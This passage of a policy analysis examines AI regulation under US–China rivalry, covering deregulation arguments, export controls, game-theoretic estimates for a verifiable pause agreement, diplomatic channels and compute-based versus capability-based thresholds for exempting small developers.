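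Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping safety rules doesn't make a country more secure. In Abiri's view, leads in AI are too brief to justify the sacrifice, since the gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and good regulation slows companies very little. Abiri adds that each country's deregulation leaves the other worse off, because unregulated AI gives other states and criminals better tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and the rush to be first makes it more likely that somebody loses control of a system.

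Brief leads are also a reason not to slow down, because a country that does could lose its lead within months. The claim that regulation barely slows development is plausible for testing and incident reports, but not for a long pause. And if both countries are worse off when both deregulate, but each gains an edge by deregulating, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which one country can't solve alone. Some duties are still worth imposing alone. Stronger protection for model weights makes copying harder, so it could lengthen the lead of the country that requires it.

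### Bringing outsiders in

A country can require anyone who sells AI there to follow its rules. The EU's AI Act works this way, so a Chinese developer that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as an American one. This gives governments with large markets some influence over foreign developers, but a developer can leave a market if complying costs more than the market is worth. Such rules also have little effect on models that a developer uses only inside China or weights that people have already downloaded.

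Controls on chips and chip-making equipment work even if the other country refuses to cooperate, but they only slow its developers and don't make them more careful. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The evidence on how well the actual controls work is mixed. Ahmed lists export controls among the reasons Chinese models may fall further behind, while The Business Times reports that Chinese developers have made recent gains, partly by adapting their models to domestic hardware, and that these gains raise questions about how useful the controls are.

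An agreement between states could bind both sets of developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives a precedent for inspections between rivals. In 1987, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals made staying out less attractive by restricting trade with countries that did not join. In the six-firm example, a similar restriction could reduce the 0.25 that outsiders take, which would lower the number of compliers needed.

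Gan estimates what an agreement to pause would need. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly races and gets away with it. If it gets caught, the other country restarts and both end up with 1. A 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

This requirement is fairly low, but it becomes harder to meet as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. The other country's time to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. Inspectors have to work faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

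These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, and on the idea that being overtaken even temporarily is a serious loss. In the same simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but once the leader restarts, it still reaches the final capability level first.

A prize for coming second could make cheating less attractive. In the deployment example, going first stops being worthwhile if the second country is guaranteed about 44 per cent of the prize. But that guarantee would be hard to believe if it came from a country that had just gained a decisive advantage.

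Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country's developers may train. There is no public sign that the talks have produced such a limit.

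VandeHei and Allen report only one response to the British proposal for a global pact, which is Hassabis's endorsement. Governments could probably agree quickly that humans must always control AI, because the principle doesn't yet require developers to do anything. To bind anyone, the pact would need tests for whether a system is under control and inspectors whom both the United States and China would admit.

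### Small and new developers

Domestic laws also exempt developers below their size thresholds. An exemption addresses Sacks's complaint about fixed costs, and it does little harm while small developers are far from the frontier. Suppose ten small, exempt firms join the six in the earlier example, and each takes 0.05 from every complier. If all six large firms comply, they get 1.5 each instead of 2. But if the small firms become capable enough for each to take 0.25 from every complier, the large firms get −0.5 each and would be better off with no law.

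The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability is already falling. By Epoch's estimates, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and it scored 126 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025 with about a fifth as much computing power, which is less than half of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold used in California and in the FRONTIER Act, although OpenAI would still be covered if it had trained any larger model.

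A law could instead base its duties on what a model can do. Every developer would run a short screening test for the most dangerous capabilities, and only models that scored high would face the full obligations. The regulator would pay for the test for developers below a certain size. This would be much closer to a uniform rule, and it would add very little work for a company that builds small custom models for banks. Developers of open-weight models would have to run the test before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

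Legislators could also exempt any model that is no more capable than one people can already download, since releasing it adds little danger. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so this would exempt most small developers. But it would also let the least careful publisher of open models, possibly one in another country, decide how capable a model everyone else could release without testing.
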